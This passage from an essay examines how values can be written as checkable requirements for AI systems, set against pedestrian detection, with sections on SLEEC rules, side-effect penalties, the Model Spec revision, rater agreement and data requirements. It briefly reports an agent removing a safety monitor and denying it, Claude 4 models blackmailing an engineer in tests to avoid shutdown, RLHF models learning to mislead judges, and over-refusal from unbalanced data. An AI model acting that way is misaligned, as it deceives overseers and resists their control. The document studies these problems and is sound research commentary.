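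Such disagreements appear when developers ask the public. Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Among the proposals, He and colleagues found one that AI should accept people of all races and religions, and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters of each could say they want AI to treat people equally, but they would choose different invariants.

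A model can be consistent and still be wrong. This is also true of detectors, but with a detector, an engineer can check by looking at the object.

### Rules that a machine can check for conflicts

Some software engineers write value requirements as SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover. A rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*", optionally with a deadline ("within") and exceptions ("unless"). The format is close enough to ordinary English for doctors and lawyers to read, but precise enough for a program to search the rules for conflicts.

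In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring and can change her mind. The researchers wrote down the system's goals, including its obligations to the patient, and software translated them into SLEEC rules. A checking tool then looked for situations where one rule requires something that another forbids.

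It found a conflict involving a patient who is outdoors. One rule required outdoor tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of the system starting it. Another forbade outdoor tracking once a switch to partial consent had taken effect. If the patient switches to partial consent at the wrong moment, the system cannot obey both rules.

The tool had found a real conflict and identified the two rules responsible. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then met to resolve it. Switching off the sensors would have compromised the system, so they agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits it, and remove the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent. The solution partly accommodated the hardware, and apparently no patient took part in the discussion. Someone who withdraws consent to tracking may not feel that anonymous tracking respects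 her wishes. The study is also preliminary, covering only one system and one negotiation.

The tool compares the rules with one another, so it cannot tell whether they express what anyone wanted. In words, the consent goal restricts monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The researchers formalised it as

∀ s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

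Here ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". As written, the formula applies only when the patient has given full consent. It forbids nothing when consent is partial, which is when the patient most needs protection. Other rules may cover that case, but if they don't, a search for conflicts would not reveal the gap, because the formula cannot conflict with another rule in a case where it forbids nothing.

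SLEEC rules are easiest to check when the system records the events that trigger them, such as a change in a consent setting. Silva Junior and colleagues describe consent as a proxy for the principle of autonomy. A program can verify that the system respects the setting, but not that the patient understood what she was agreeing to.

### Side effects as the stronger substitute

"Do no harm" contains an undefinable word, but "change as little as possible" might not. A developer who uses reinforcement learning can subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward:

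R′ = R − λ · d(s, s₀)

R is the reward for doing the task, s is the state of the world afterwards, and s₀ is the state the world would have been in if the system had done nothing. The function d measures the difference between s and s₀, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The hope is that a system that changes very little cannot do much harm, just as a car that avoids every obstacle cannot hit a pedestrian.

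The guarantee is weaker than for obstacles because small changes can be harmful. An assistant that emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer changes very little, at least as a computer would measure it. A system that ignores a fire alarm gets no penalty, since the building would also have burned down if the system had done nothing. Developers could weight some changes more heavily in d, but to choose the weights they would have to decide which changes are bad.

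The other difficulty is that the substitute can stop the system from doing its task. Suppose the developer of the assistant asked to free up disk space wants to protect the wedding photographs without defining which files people care about. The rule "never delete a file permanently" would protect them. An ordinary program could enforce the rule by moving files to a recycle bin, but files in the bin still take up disk space, so the assistant could not do what the user asked. The formula has the same problem. If λ is high enough, the best policy is to do nothing, and if it is low, the system will accept serious side effects for a sufficiently large reward. The substitute works better when caution interferes little with the task. For example, an assistant that edits a report can keep the old version.

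In a written counterpart to the penalty, OpenAI asks its models to minimise irreversible actions, keep actions proportionate to the objective and avoid bad surprises, while balancing this against finishing the task quickly and well. This balancing gives up the guarantee to make the assistant more useful. In October 2026 the company went further and moved the principle on side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. A new root-level rule also requires the model to treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise.

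### The reply from legal interpretation

He et al. argue that AI developers should borrow the methods lawyers have used for centuries to handle vague and conflicting rules. To measure the problem in AI, they took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, rewrote them as stand-alone rules, and had five language models judge whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent.

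The rewriting probably explains some of this. Anthropic had written the principles for choosing the better of two responses, and that rule makes little sense as an absolute requirement for a question about spreadsheets. The judges were also small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and told all five judges to follow the same interpretive strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. On each rule, judges disagreed the most or nearly the most when they had no shared strategy, but the strategies that helped varied from rule to rule.

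The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. For this they had one model judge each conversation twelve times, using a different interpretive strategy each time, and measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible verdicts y, and p(y) is the share of the twelve readings with verdict y. D is 0 if all twelve agree, 1 if they split six to six, and about 0.41 if one differs from the other eleven. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered D. They tested the resulting wordings on 5,000 other conversations.

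| Original rule | Revised rule | Average D |
|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy, family and property | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| "Minimize" overall threats to humanity | "Prioritize actions that reduce" global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
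| "Minimize" long-term risks for humanity | "Prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 → 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. Readers can disagree about whether a pancake recipe meets the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it obviously meets the revised one, since it doesn't promote torture. Much of the gain in agreement may therefore come from requiring less of the model. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but someone who wanted the model to speak out against torture would see one. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgements may still differ from what a rule's author intended.

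Courts also have ways to resolve conflicts between laws. In the United States, federal law overrides state law, much as root-level instructions override a user's. Under one traditional principle, if lawmakers adopt two truly contradictory provisions at the same time, neither takes effect. OpenAI makes a similar comparison, noting that a written constitution cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to supplement it.

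This is a good argument that rules can be useful without being complete, but a less convincing one that developers already have the problem under control. A court's reading of a law is public, and the losing side can often appeal. A language model interprets its rules anew in each conversation, usually without anyone reviewing the result. He et al. similarly say that current training methods have no comparable protections.

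### The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions "don't explicitly address". OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance.

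The cuts fell mainly on rules about style, so they don't amount to an admission that rules had failed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style will now adapt to what people prefer, while firm safety boundaries remain and the guidance on side effects has grown longer. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the hierarchy of instructions essentially the same. He still describes the principles as rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI therefore kept its prohibitions and gave up detailed instructions mostly where mistakes do little damage and people want different things. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style.

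Better models may explain some of the cuts. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had written that some of its rules existed because models were not intelligent enough to work out the right behaviour. For instance, it had once told models to show their work on difficult calculations, which they now do without being told. But OpenAI also argued that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values, and that people need a public text they can argue about. On that view, developers can drop a rule when models reliably infer the behaviour it describes, but still need rules that record a choice between values.

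The revision is evidence of what OpenAI thinks rules can do. It is too early to say how well the new balance works, and OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Mowshowitz points out that the five values will also conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. One difficult case is a user about to send an angry email he may regret. The document says the model may raise this with him, but must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

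## Human judgement as the standard of correctness

Engineers can require that snow should not change a pedestrian's label, but the requirement needs a limit because enough snow will hide anyone. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human decisions. If a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. Engineers can apply this rule without defining a pedestrian, but they need to know how much snow, blur or darkness it takes to change people's decisions.

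### How much frost people tolerate

One way to measure a change would be by the setting on the program that makes it. But the same setting can have opposite effects, since brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see and brightening a pale one makes it harder. Hu and colleagues instead compare the altered image x′ with the original x and calculate the visual change, Δv:

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

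VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in the altered version. Δv is therefore 0 for an image that looks as good as the original and 1 for an image that has lost all of that information.

About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness. For each kind they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image, 80,000 in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people's performance fell by a statistically significant amount. Changes below that point form the human-tolerated range.

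For frost, people's accuracy did not drop until Δv reached 0.84, and their answers continued to match those for the original images until 0.91. These limits apply only to photographs like the ones in the experiment. For a collection of tiny, blurry photographs, both limits were 0.61.

### Correct answers and unchanged answers

The two limits belong to different requirements. Correctness-preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on images frosted up to 0.84 as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model, up to 0.91, to keep the label it gave the original as often as it does when the image has barely changed. Engineers need correct labels to check the first requirement, but they can check the second on unannotated footage.

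A model can meet either requirement and fail the other. If it misses the same ten cars with and without frost, its predictions are stable, but those ten are wrong. If it misses ten cars in the clear images and ten different cars in the frosted ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but it has changed its answer on twenty images.

Both requirements compare a model only with itself. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a model meets correctness-preservation because its accuracy is one third on both the original and the brightened images. The detector that always answers "no" would pass again, so engineers need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear images.

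Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers that were state of the art at the time, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Most of the gaps were small, however. ResNet50, a widely used network, was right about 99.57 per cent of the original images and 99.07 per cent of the frosted ones. The test was also severe. To pass, a model needed

Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0

where Δm is the estimated loss of accuracy and σ is the spread of that estimate across batches of test images. For ResNet50 on images with added noise, σ was 0.0061, so the model would have had to be about one percentage point *more* accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. It was already right about 99.5 per cent of the clean images, so at that spread even a perfect score on the noisy images would have failed. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the verdict that every model failed.

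### What newer models do

Two years later, much the same team ran a larger comparison, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). It tested 7,718 people, using 14 kinds of image change over the whole range from the untouched image to an unrecognisable one. No model matched human accuracy throughout the range. With one common type of noise, 3 of 21 models matched people's consistency. The gaps between models and people were widest for blur.

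The best models have since caught up with people on some tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as covering the object with stickers or rebuilding the image as a mosaic of other pictures. It compared 58 vision models with 19 people tested in a laboratory. On three of the distortions, including stickers, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. On the other three, people and models performed similarly, though people were still more accurate on the most extreme version of one.

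The models do not seem to succeed in the way people do. Li and colleagues measured how much models and people made mistakes on the same images. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) likewise found that no model's mistakes resemble people's as closely as people's mistakes resemble one another's.

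Models that handle both images and text still have some ordinary weaknesses. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that they cope fairly well with many common kinds of image damage but less well with noise, blur and snow, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds them highly sensitive to spatial distortion and resampling. These later studies show that human performance is no longer an upper limit, but none of them repeated the 2022 pass-or-fail test, so they don't show whether a current model would pass it.

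Li and colleagues could tell that a model had beaten people only because they had a source of truth other than their participants' answers. They knew that a picture showed a boat before they covered it with stickers. Developers who want to know whether a model's value judgements are better than people's rarely have a source of truth other than human judgement.

### What the standard assumes

Human judgement works as a standard if people mostly agree with one another, would give the same answer later, are good at the task, and are not swayed by the system under test. These conditions nearly hold for recognising cars. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, participants never saw the models' answers. Each condition needs checking separately for values, because the conditions can fail for different reasons.

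### Whether people agree

Toxicity detection falls between learning perception and learning values. Websites train classifiers to find toxic comments much as carmakers train detectors to find pedestrians, but whether a comment is toxic is partly a question of values. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of comments. This count is broad because it includes disagreements over whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform. Carelessness does not explain all the disagreement, because participants' own experience of harassment influenced their answers. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that such variation is often genuine and that developers lose information when they reduce it to a single label.

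If people disagree, a standard based on human judgement has to specify whose judgement counts. In jury learning, a content moderator chooses the mix of annotators whose opinions the classifier should follow. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, moderators chose more diverse groups than the full set of annotators, and this changed 14 per cent of decisions about toxicity. A carmaker, by contrast, could presumably replace one group of competent annotators with another and get almost the same pedestrian labels.

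The best-known figures for agreement on preference comparisons date from 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters about 63 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time. These raters were comparing the output of much weaker models. Agreement could now be higher if the instructions are clearer, or lower because it's harder to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one.

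A figure like 73 per cent has at least two explanations. Suppose every comparison has a better response, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.73 when p is about 0.84. Now suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but in every comparison 84 per cent of raters sincerely prefer one response and 16 per cent prefer the other. Two raters chosen at random will again agree 73 per cent of the time. If the raters are making mistakes, a developer can hire more of them and take the majority answer. If they sincerely disagree, hiring more of them only gives a better estimate of how large the majority is.

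### Whether people agree with themselves

Developers can distinguish these explanations by asking the same raters the same questions again. Raters who make random mistakes will often contradict their earlier answers, while raters with firm but different preferences will repeat them.

People often label the same item differently when asked again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. In an older experiment, nine machine learning experts sorted 200 web pages into categories, then did so again four weeks later. On average, about 81 per cent of their labels stayed the same. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites this result as a problem for safety engineers, because a model trained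 on such labels learns their inconsistencies, which are difficult to detect.

The web page experiment also suggests that some changes of mind are not random, since six of the nine experts shifted their labels by more than chance would explain. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) describes how a person's idea of a category changes while they label examples. Someone collecting pages about travel might accept an airline's page for investors on Monday and, after seeing twenty more like it, decide on Friday that it doesn't belong. The later label may well be better. The study found that people labeled more consistently when they used a tool that let them group doubtful cases and decide them together.

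Raters can use the same tool for value judgements, but a change of mind is harder to interpret there. A rater who has read hundreds of insults may start to let milder ones through. Her labels look the same whether she has learned to distinguish banter from abuse or has simply got used to abuse.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution*, by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, combines both kinds of measurement. It estimates how often annotators contradict themselves, uses this to separate stable opinions from noise, and then compares a classifier's answers with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority's. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With this correction, the score on a toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73. The classifier had learned the majority's answer well, but many people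 had stable opinions that differed from it. This helps explain why classifiers with excellent test results annoy so many of the people affected by their decisions.

### Whether a pedestrian wants to cross

An intention is a fact about one person, so human judgement might seem a better standard for it than for toxicity. For *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) took short clips of 1,842 pedestrians from Toronto driving footage and asked viewers, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Viewers answered on a five-point scale from a definite yes to a definite no. Five people watched every clip in a laboratory, and more than 700 people online together gave ten more answers per clip.

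The researchers report very high agreement. They use the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the clips rather than between the viewers. It was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, where 1 would be perfect. But these figures describe the average of five or ten viewers. If R is the figure for an average of k viewers, the usual estimate for a single viewer is

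r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives 0.87 for a single laboratory viewer and 0.57 for a single online viewer. A panel's average is therefore a much more reliable reference than one person's label.

Viewers judged that 1,410 of the pedestrians wanted to cross. Of these, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. Only two people crossed when viewers had not expected them to. This is reassuring for a carmaker, since expecting too many crossings mostly just slows the car down. But nobody knows how many of the 898 wanted to cross and how many were doing something else, such as waiting for a bus. Rasouli and colleagues did not ask the pedestrians, because they considered street interviews infeasible. The high correlations show that viewers agreed with one another, but they are weaker evidence that the viewers were right.

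In *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) object that such labels mix a general plan to cross the road with an intention to step out now, which can change from moment to moment. They had 74 licensed drivers annotate 196 encounters frame by frame, with 9 to 24 drivers per encounter, and kept the disagreements. Developers can use these disagreements in training by weighting each case's loss by 1 − d, where d is the share of annotators who reject the majority answer. A car can also slow down when people would be unsure. Caution makes sense here because the annotators are uncertain about a fact. When raters disagree about whether a joke is cruel, there may be no fact for them to be uncertain about.

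### Asking the person

The pedestrian could in principle have settled the matter by saying, "I was waiting for the bus." People can misremember or make excuses, but they usually know what they meant better than a stranger watching a video. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant to free up disk space can look at what it deleted and say whether that was what she wanted. Developers can therefore often replace raters' guesses about intentions with the user's own answer, provided they ask before the mistake has caused harm.

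Confirmation is less conclusive for values than for perception. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to lend his brother money for a restaurant, and rates a warm, encouraging reply highly. A week later he learns that his brother has gambling debts, and thinks the reply was terrible. A year later he wonders whether he only wanted to lend the money because it was easier than talking to his brother. He is sincere each time, but his judgements support different labels for the same reply.

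Perception has a mild version of this problem. Hu and colleagues gave their participants a fifth of a second per image, while the original labellers could take as long as they needed. Looking longer at a car generally brings people closer to the same answer, but two thoughtful people can end up further apart after reflecting longer about a loan to a brother.

A requirement on a value model therefore has to state whose judgement counts and under what conditions. A developer can easily test part of this by having raters judge a response, showing them the relevant facts, and counting how many change their minds. If many do, the first judgements were a poor reference. But facts alone can't determine how much reflection is enough, and whoever chooses which facts to show has some influence over the result.

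### Whether people are good at the task

Ronny Fernandez, who credits the point to Ege Erdil, raises a more basic objection to the comparison with perception. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so a model trained on their judgements learns to recognise faces. But people are much worse at recognising which outcomes are valuable, or which plans would bring them about. A model trained on those judgements learns what *looks* valuable to people, which may include outcomes they would reject if they understood them better.

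One reply is that people are not perfect at recognising faces either, so the difference is one of degree. On this view, people are still far better at recognising faces than valuable outcomes, and their greater agreement about faces may matter more than their greater accuracy.

The reply is right about perfection, but it matters more whether people make the same mistakes. If five raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If a response misleads people so that each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, and adding more raters makes this worse. Such shared mistakes also produce high agreement. Consensus is therefore useful evidence only when we have another reason to think people can do the task. An investigator can check a judgement about a face by taking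 a second photograph or meeting the person, but the first clear evidence about a plan to reform a country's pensions may take thirty years to appear.

Shared mistakes would do particular harm under a requirement like Hu and colleagues'. Suppose a developer applies it to a reward model that scores medical advice, so that any change that doesn't affect raters' judgements must not affect the score. Changing the font doesn't affect their judgements, so the score should rightly stay the same. But changing a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 may not affect them either, if the raters aren't doctors. The score would then have to stay the same even though the new dose is an overdose. This problem rarely arises with frost, because engineers know that a picture of a car is still a picture of a car after frost is added. For advice, as for moral judgements, someone first has to say which changes are harmless.

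### Whether the system influences its judges

Raters usually compare text generated by the model being trained. They tend to approve of correct answers, but also of flattering or confident ones, and training reinforces all of these.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems, all with known correct answers. After RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The researchers had not trained the model to deceive anyone. The time limits made the judges weaker than they might have been, but many real raters and users are also in a hurry.

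In driving, too, a system can change what it is trying to predict. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down may decide to cross because of it. But the pedestrian's decision is visible a moment later, and the car did not influence the people who labelled the video. Developers of language models can recover some of this independence by collecting judgements before raters see the model's answer, or by having people who never use the model check a sample. They can't as easily undo a chatbot's influence on someone who has consulted it every day for two years.

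### When the work exceeds its judges

All these problems get worse when a model produces work that its judges could not have produced and cannot fully check. Their approval then depends increasingly on how convincing the work is. Some work can be judged by another standard. For example, a program can check a formal proof line by line, and engineers can run code on test cases. In these areas a model can surpass people and still be held to a standard, as Li and colleagues' models could be when they recognised boats under stickers.

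Where no such check exists, developers can try to make the judges better. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) by giving people an unreliable chatbot to help with questions that were too hard for them. The participants did considerably better with the chatbot than either did alone. The researchers could measure the improvement because they already had the correct answers. The design resembles the distortion experiments, except that it puts the judge at a disadvantage instead of damaging the picture.

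That is encouraging for questions with answers that experts already know. It helps less when the model is better than the experts, and less still when the question is about values and there are no agreed experts. Suppose a model draws up a thirty-year development plan for a town. Accountants can check the budget, and hydrologists can compare the flood forecasts with their own. The residents are the ones to judge whether the town would be a good place to live. They can judge the plan now, with limited understanding of what it would bring. After thirty years they could judge it much better, but by then the plan will have influenced who lives there and what they have come to like.

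## Data requirements

The labels in a training set are limited by human judgement, but developers can choose the inputs and write requirements for them. An engineer who cannot define a pedestrian can still require training images of people at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. This data requirement restricts the examples instead of the model's behaviour, so engineers can check it before training.

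The criteria for data in AMLAS, the York method for building safety cases, are relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied these criteria to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the code, the data and the whole safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

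### A country road with one pedestrian

When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look too different from the training data. Before the car brakes, SMIRK does a last check against simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.

The developers deliberately kept the operating domain tiny. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane road between green fields, in clear weather, with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even for this road, the safety case needed 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence. They include 20 data requirements, of which these are typical:

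| Criterion | Question | SMIRK's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the examples belong to the operating domain? | Images show a road from a vehicle, with the camera placed as on the car |
| Completeness | Do they span the domain? | All pedestrian types and viewing angles, distances of 10 to 100 m, paces from standing to 15 km/h, partial views |
| Balance | How are they distributed? | Fair representation by gender and age, and both positive and negative examples |
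| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension |

Borg and colleagues adapted most of these requirements from those for an earlier pedestrian detector. They replaced the word "sufficient" in the completeness requirements with more specific wording, because engineers can argue indefinitely about whether a range of distances is sufficient.

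In a small domain, developers can also work through the combinations of conditions. For a pedestrian crossing from the left, the developers scripted 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 starting distances, which makes 280 scenarios. With crossings from the right and walks along the road, each simulated person appears in 616 scenarios, and the eight people together in 4,928. The simulator records which pixels belong to the person, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

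### What the requirements let through

The slowest pedestrian in those scripts walks at 1 metre per second, so the scripts include no stationary pedestrians, although the completeness requirement includes them. This omission seems to have done no harm, because SMIRK later braked for stationary pedestrians in testing.

Balance was harder to achieve. Across the whole data set, 50 per cent of the pedestrians are men, 37.5 per cent are women and 12.5 per cent are children. But the developers kept each simulated person in only one part of the data, and the part they used for training contains two men, one woman and no children. The pedestrian detector still found 99.4 per cent of the children within 80 metres.

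The anomaly detector worked less well for a construction worker, the only man in the final verification data. Adding it raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600, probably because he looked unlike the three people in the training data. Misses of the only woman rose from 74 to 87. SMIRK is allowed to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it passed because its overall rate was 3.2 per cent. The published counts imply a rate of between 8 and 9 per cent for the construction worker alone. A balance requirement for the training data or a performance requirement for each type of pedestrian might have prevented this.

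Negative examples were difficult too, because a simulator contains only what someone puts in it. The only objects other than pedestrians in the training images were cylinders, which appeared in 0.23 per cent of the images. Borg and colleagues found these images essential for teaching the network to tell people from simple shapes. The network still mistook some cones, spheres and pyramids for pedestrians, and SMIRK needed the anomaly detector to reject them. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to write requirements for negative examples in simulated data.

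A label can meet its requirement and still cause a correct detection to be scored as an error. SMIRK's developers scored each predicted box by dividing the area it shared with the labelled box by the total area the two covered, and counted scores of at least 0.5 as correct. In one image, the labelled box was much larger because it included what was probably a single pixel of the pedestrian below a visible arm. The network found the pedestrian but drew a smaller box, which scored 0.3 and was counted as a false positive.

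### Sampling by risk

Engineers can make up for the rarity of emergencies with risk-weighted sampling, which gives dangerous situations a larger share of the data than they have on the road. One simple version sets the share q of each kind of situation x by

q(x) ∝ p(x) · c(x)

where p(x) is how often the situation occurs, c(x) is how much harm a mistake would do, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a child runs into the road in 1 scene out of 1,000, and a mistake there is 100 times as harmful as elsewhere. Such scenes then make up 100/1,099 of the data, or about 9 per cent.

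Test results on these data no longer describe ordinary driving. If a detector fails in 10 per cent of the dangerous scenes and 1 per cent of the others, its failure rate is 1.8 per cent on the weighted data but 1.0 per cent on the road. Engineers can convert one figure into the other by weighting each result by p(x)/q(x). A model trained on so many emergencies may also brake when there is none. Borg and colleagues point out that a driver has no chance to counteract such braking, which can be fatal.

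SMIRK's developers based their mix of pedestrians on deadly accidents in Sweden, then raised the share of women for fairness:

| | Population | Accidents | Deadly accidents | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

Counting all accidents would have more than doubled the share of young people. So even in driving, risk weighting depends on which harms someone decides to count. An AI developer has to make many more such decisions. To give manipulative conversations the right weight, for example, someone would have to compare the harm to a lonely customer whom a chatbot persuades to keep a subscription with the harm to a citizen whom it persuades not to vote.

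### Why practitioners find data hard to specify

Real projects have to handle more than SMIRK's empty road. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies that work on perception for driving. Interviewees could often work out how accurate a system had to be from what it had to do, but found it much harder to work out from this how precise the annotations had to be. One said that the person who knows the system's requirements passes them to developers, who then have to estimate what accuracy they need from the data. Another said that even image quality is very difficult to quantify. Engineers can set measurable requirements for sharpness, but the effect on a model's performance is "not at all linear".

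Annotation instructions don't anticipate every case. One company's annotators had to mark whether each vehicle was in the same lane as the camera car, and were confused when the camera car was changing lanes. Companies also have to guess which classes they will need in future, and one interviewee's answer was to specify many. Some clients ask for more precision than their own recordings allow. For such reasons, one participant said, companies have to develop the specification gradually with their annotation suppliers. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer account of the same interviews, cites earlier research that found a lack of guidelines for selecting training data.

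If a detector performs badly at night or in snow, the interviewees can collect more images from those conditions and measure whether it improves, because people can check the labels. Developers of value models often lack this advantage.

### The four criteria applied to conversations

Relevance and completeness have clear counterparts for language models, and a study from Anthropic shows what can happen when developers neglect them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In the tests, the model worked as an agent that could use tools, but nearly all of the training meant to make it harmless consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. When they added tool definitions and more varied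 instructions to some of the training conversations, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

A lack of conversations with tools is an easy gap to describe once someone has noticed it, but conversations have no short list of dimensions like speed, angle and distance. A behaviour document can supply a partial list. For one data set, Kutasov and colleagues divided Anthropic's constitution into sections and generated scenarios for them. A developer can check that every section has examples, but not that the document covers everything that matters.

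Balanced data include both requests that the model should refuse and similar-looking ones that it should answer. Without the latter, the model may learn to refuse them all. Preference labels are accurate if they match the reference judgement, so any problem with that judgement is also a problem for accuracy. If developers instead train on stories or articles about the behaviour document, these texts are accurate if they represent the document faithfully. People can check a sample, but with millions of words they will mostly rely on another model.

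### Data requirements for "does not manipulate the user"

A developer who wants a model not to manipulate its users could start with one requirement under each criterion:

| Criterion | Requirement | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | In each conversation, the model could influence what the user believes or does | Language, length, available tools | Which conversations to exclude, since almost any answer can influence someone |
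| Completeness | Examples cover every combination of 6 topics, 8 techniques and 5 conversation lengths | Whether all 240 combinations have examples | Whether the list omits a technique |
| Balance | Each manipulative reply has a counterpart that tries to persuade the same user honestly | Number and length of replies | Whether manipulation is the only difference between the two |
| Accuracy | Raters label a reply "manipulative" if and only if it is | Whether raters agree and follow the manual | Whether they are right |

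Accuracy is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to stop taking his blood pressure tablets because they make him tired. The chatbot explains the risk of a stroke and adds that he will surely want to dance at his daughter's wedding. One rater calls the wedding remark manipulative because it plays on his feelings. Another calls it good advice because his daughter is a reason for him to stay healthy. A labelling manual could settle the case by allowing emotional appeals that rest on true and relevant facts. But that rule would also allow a reply that gives only the true facts in favour of one choice.

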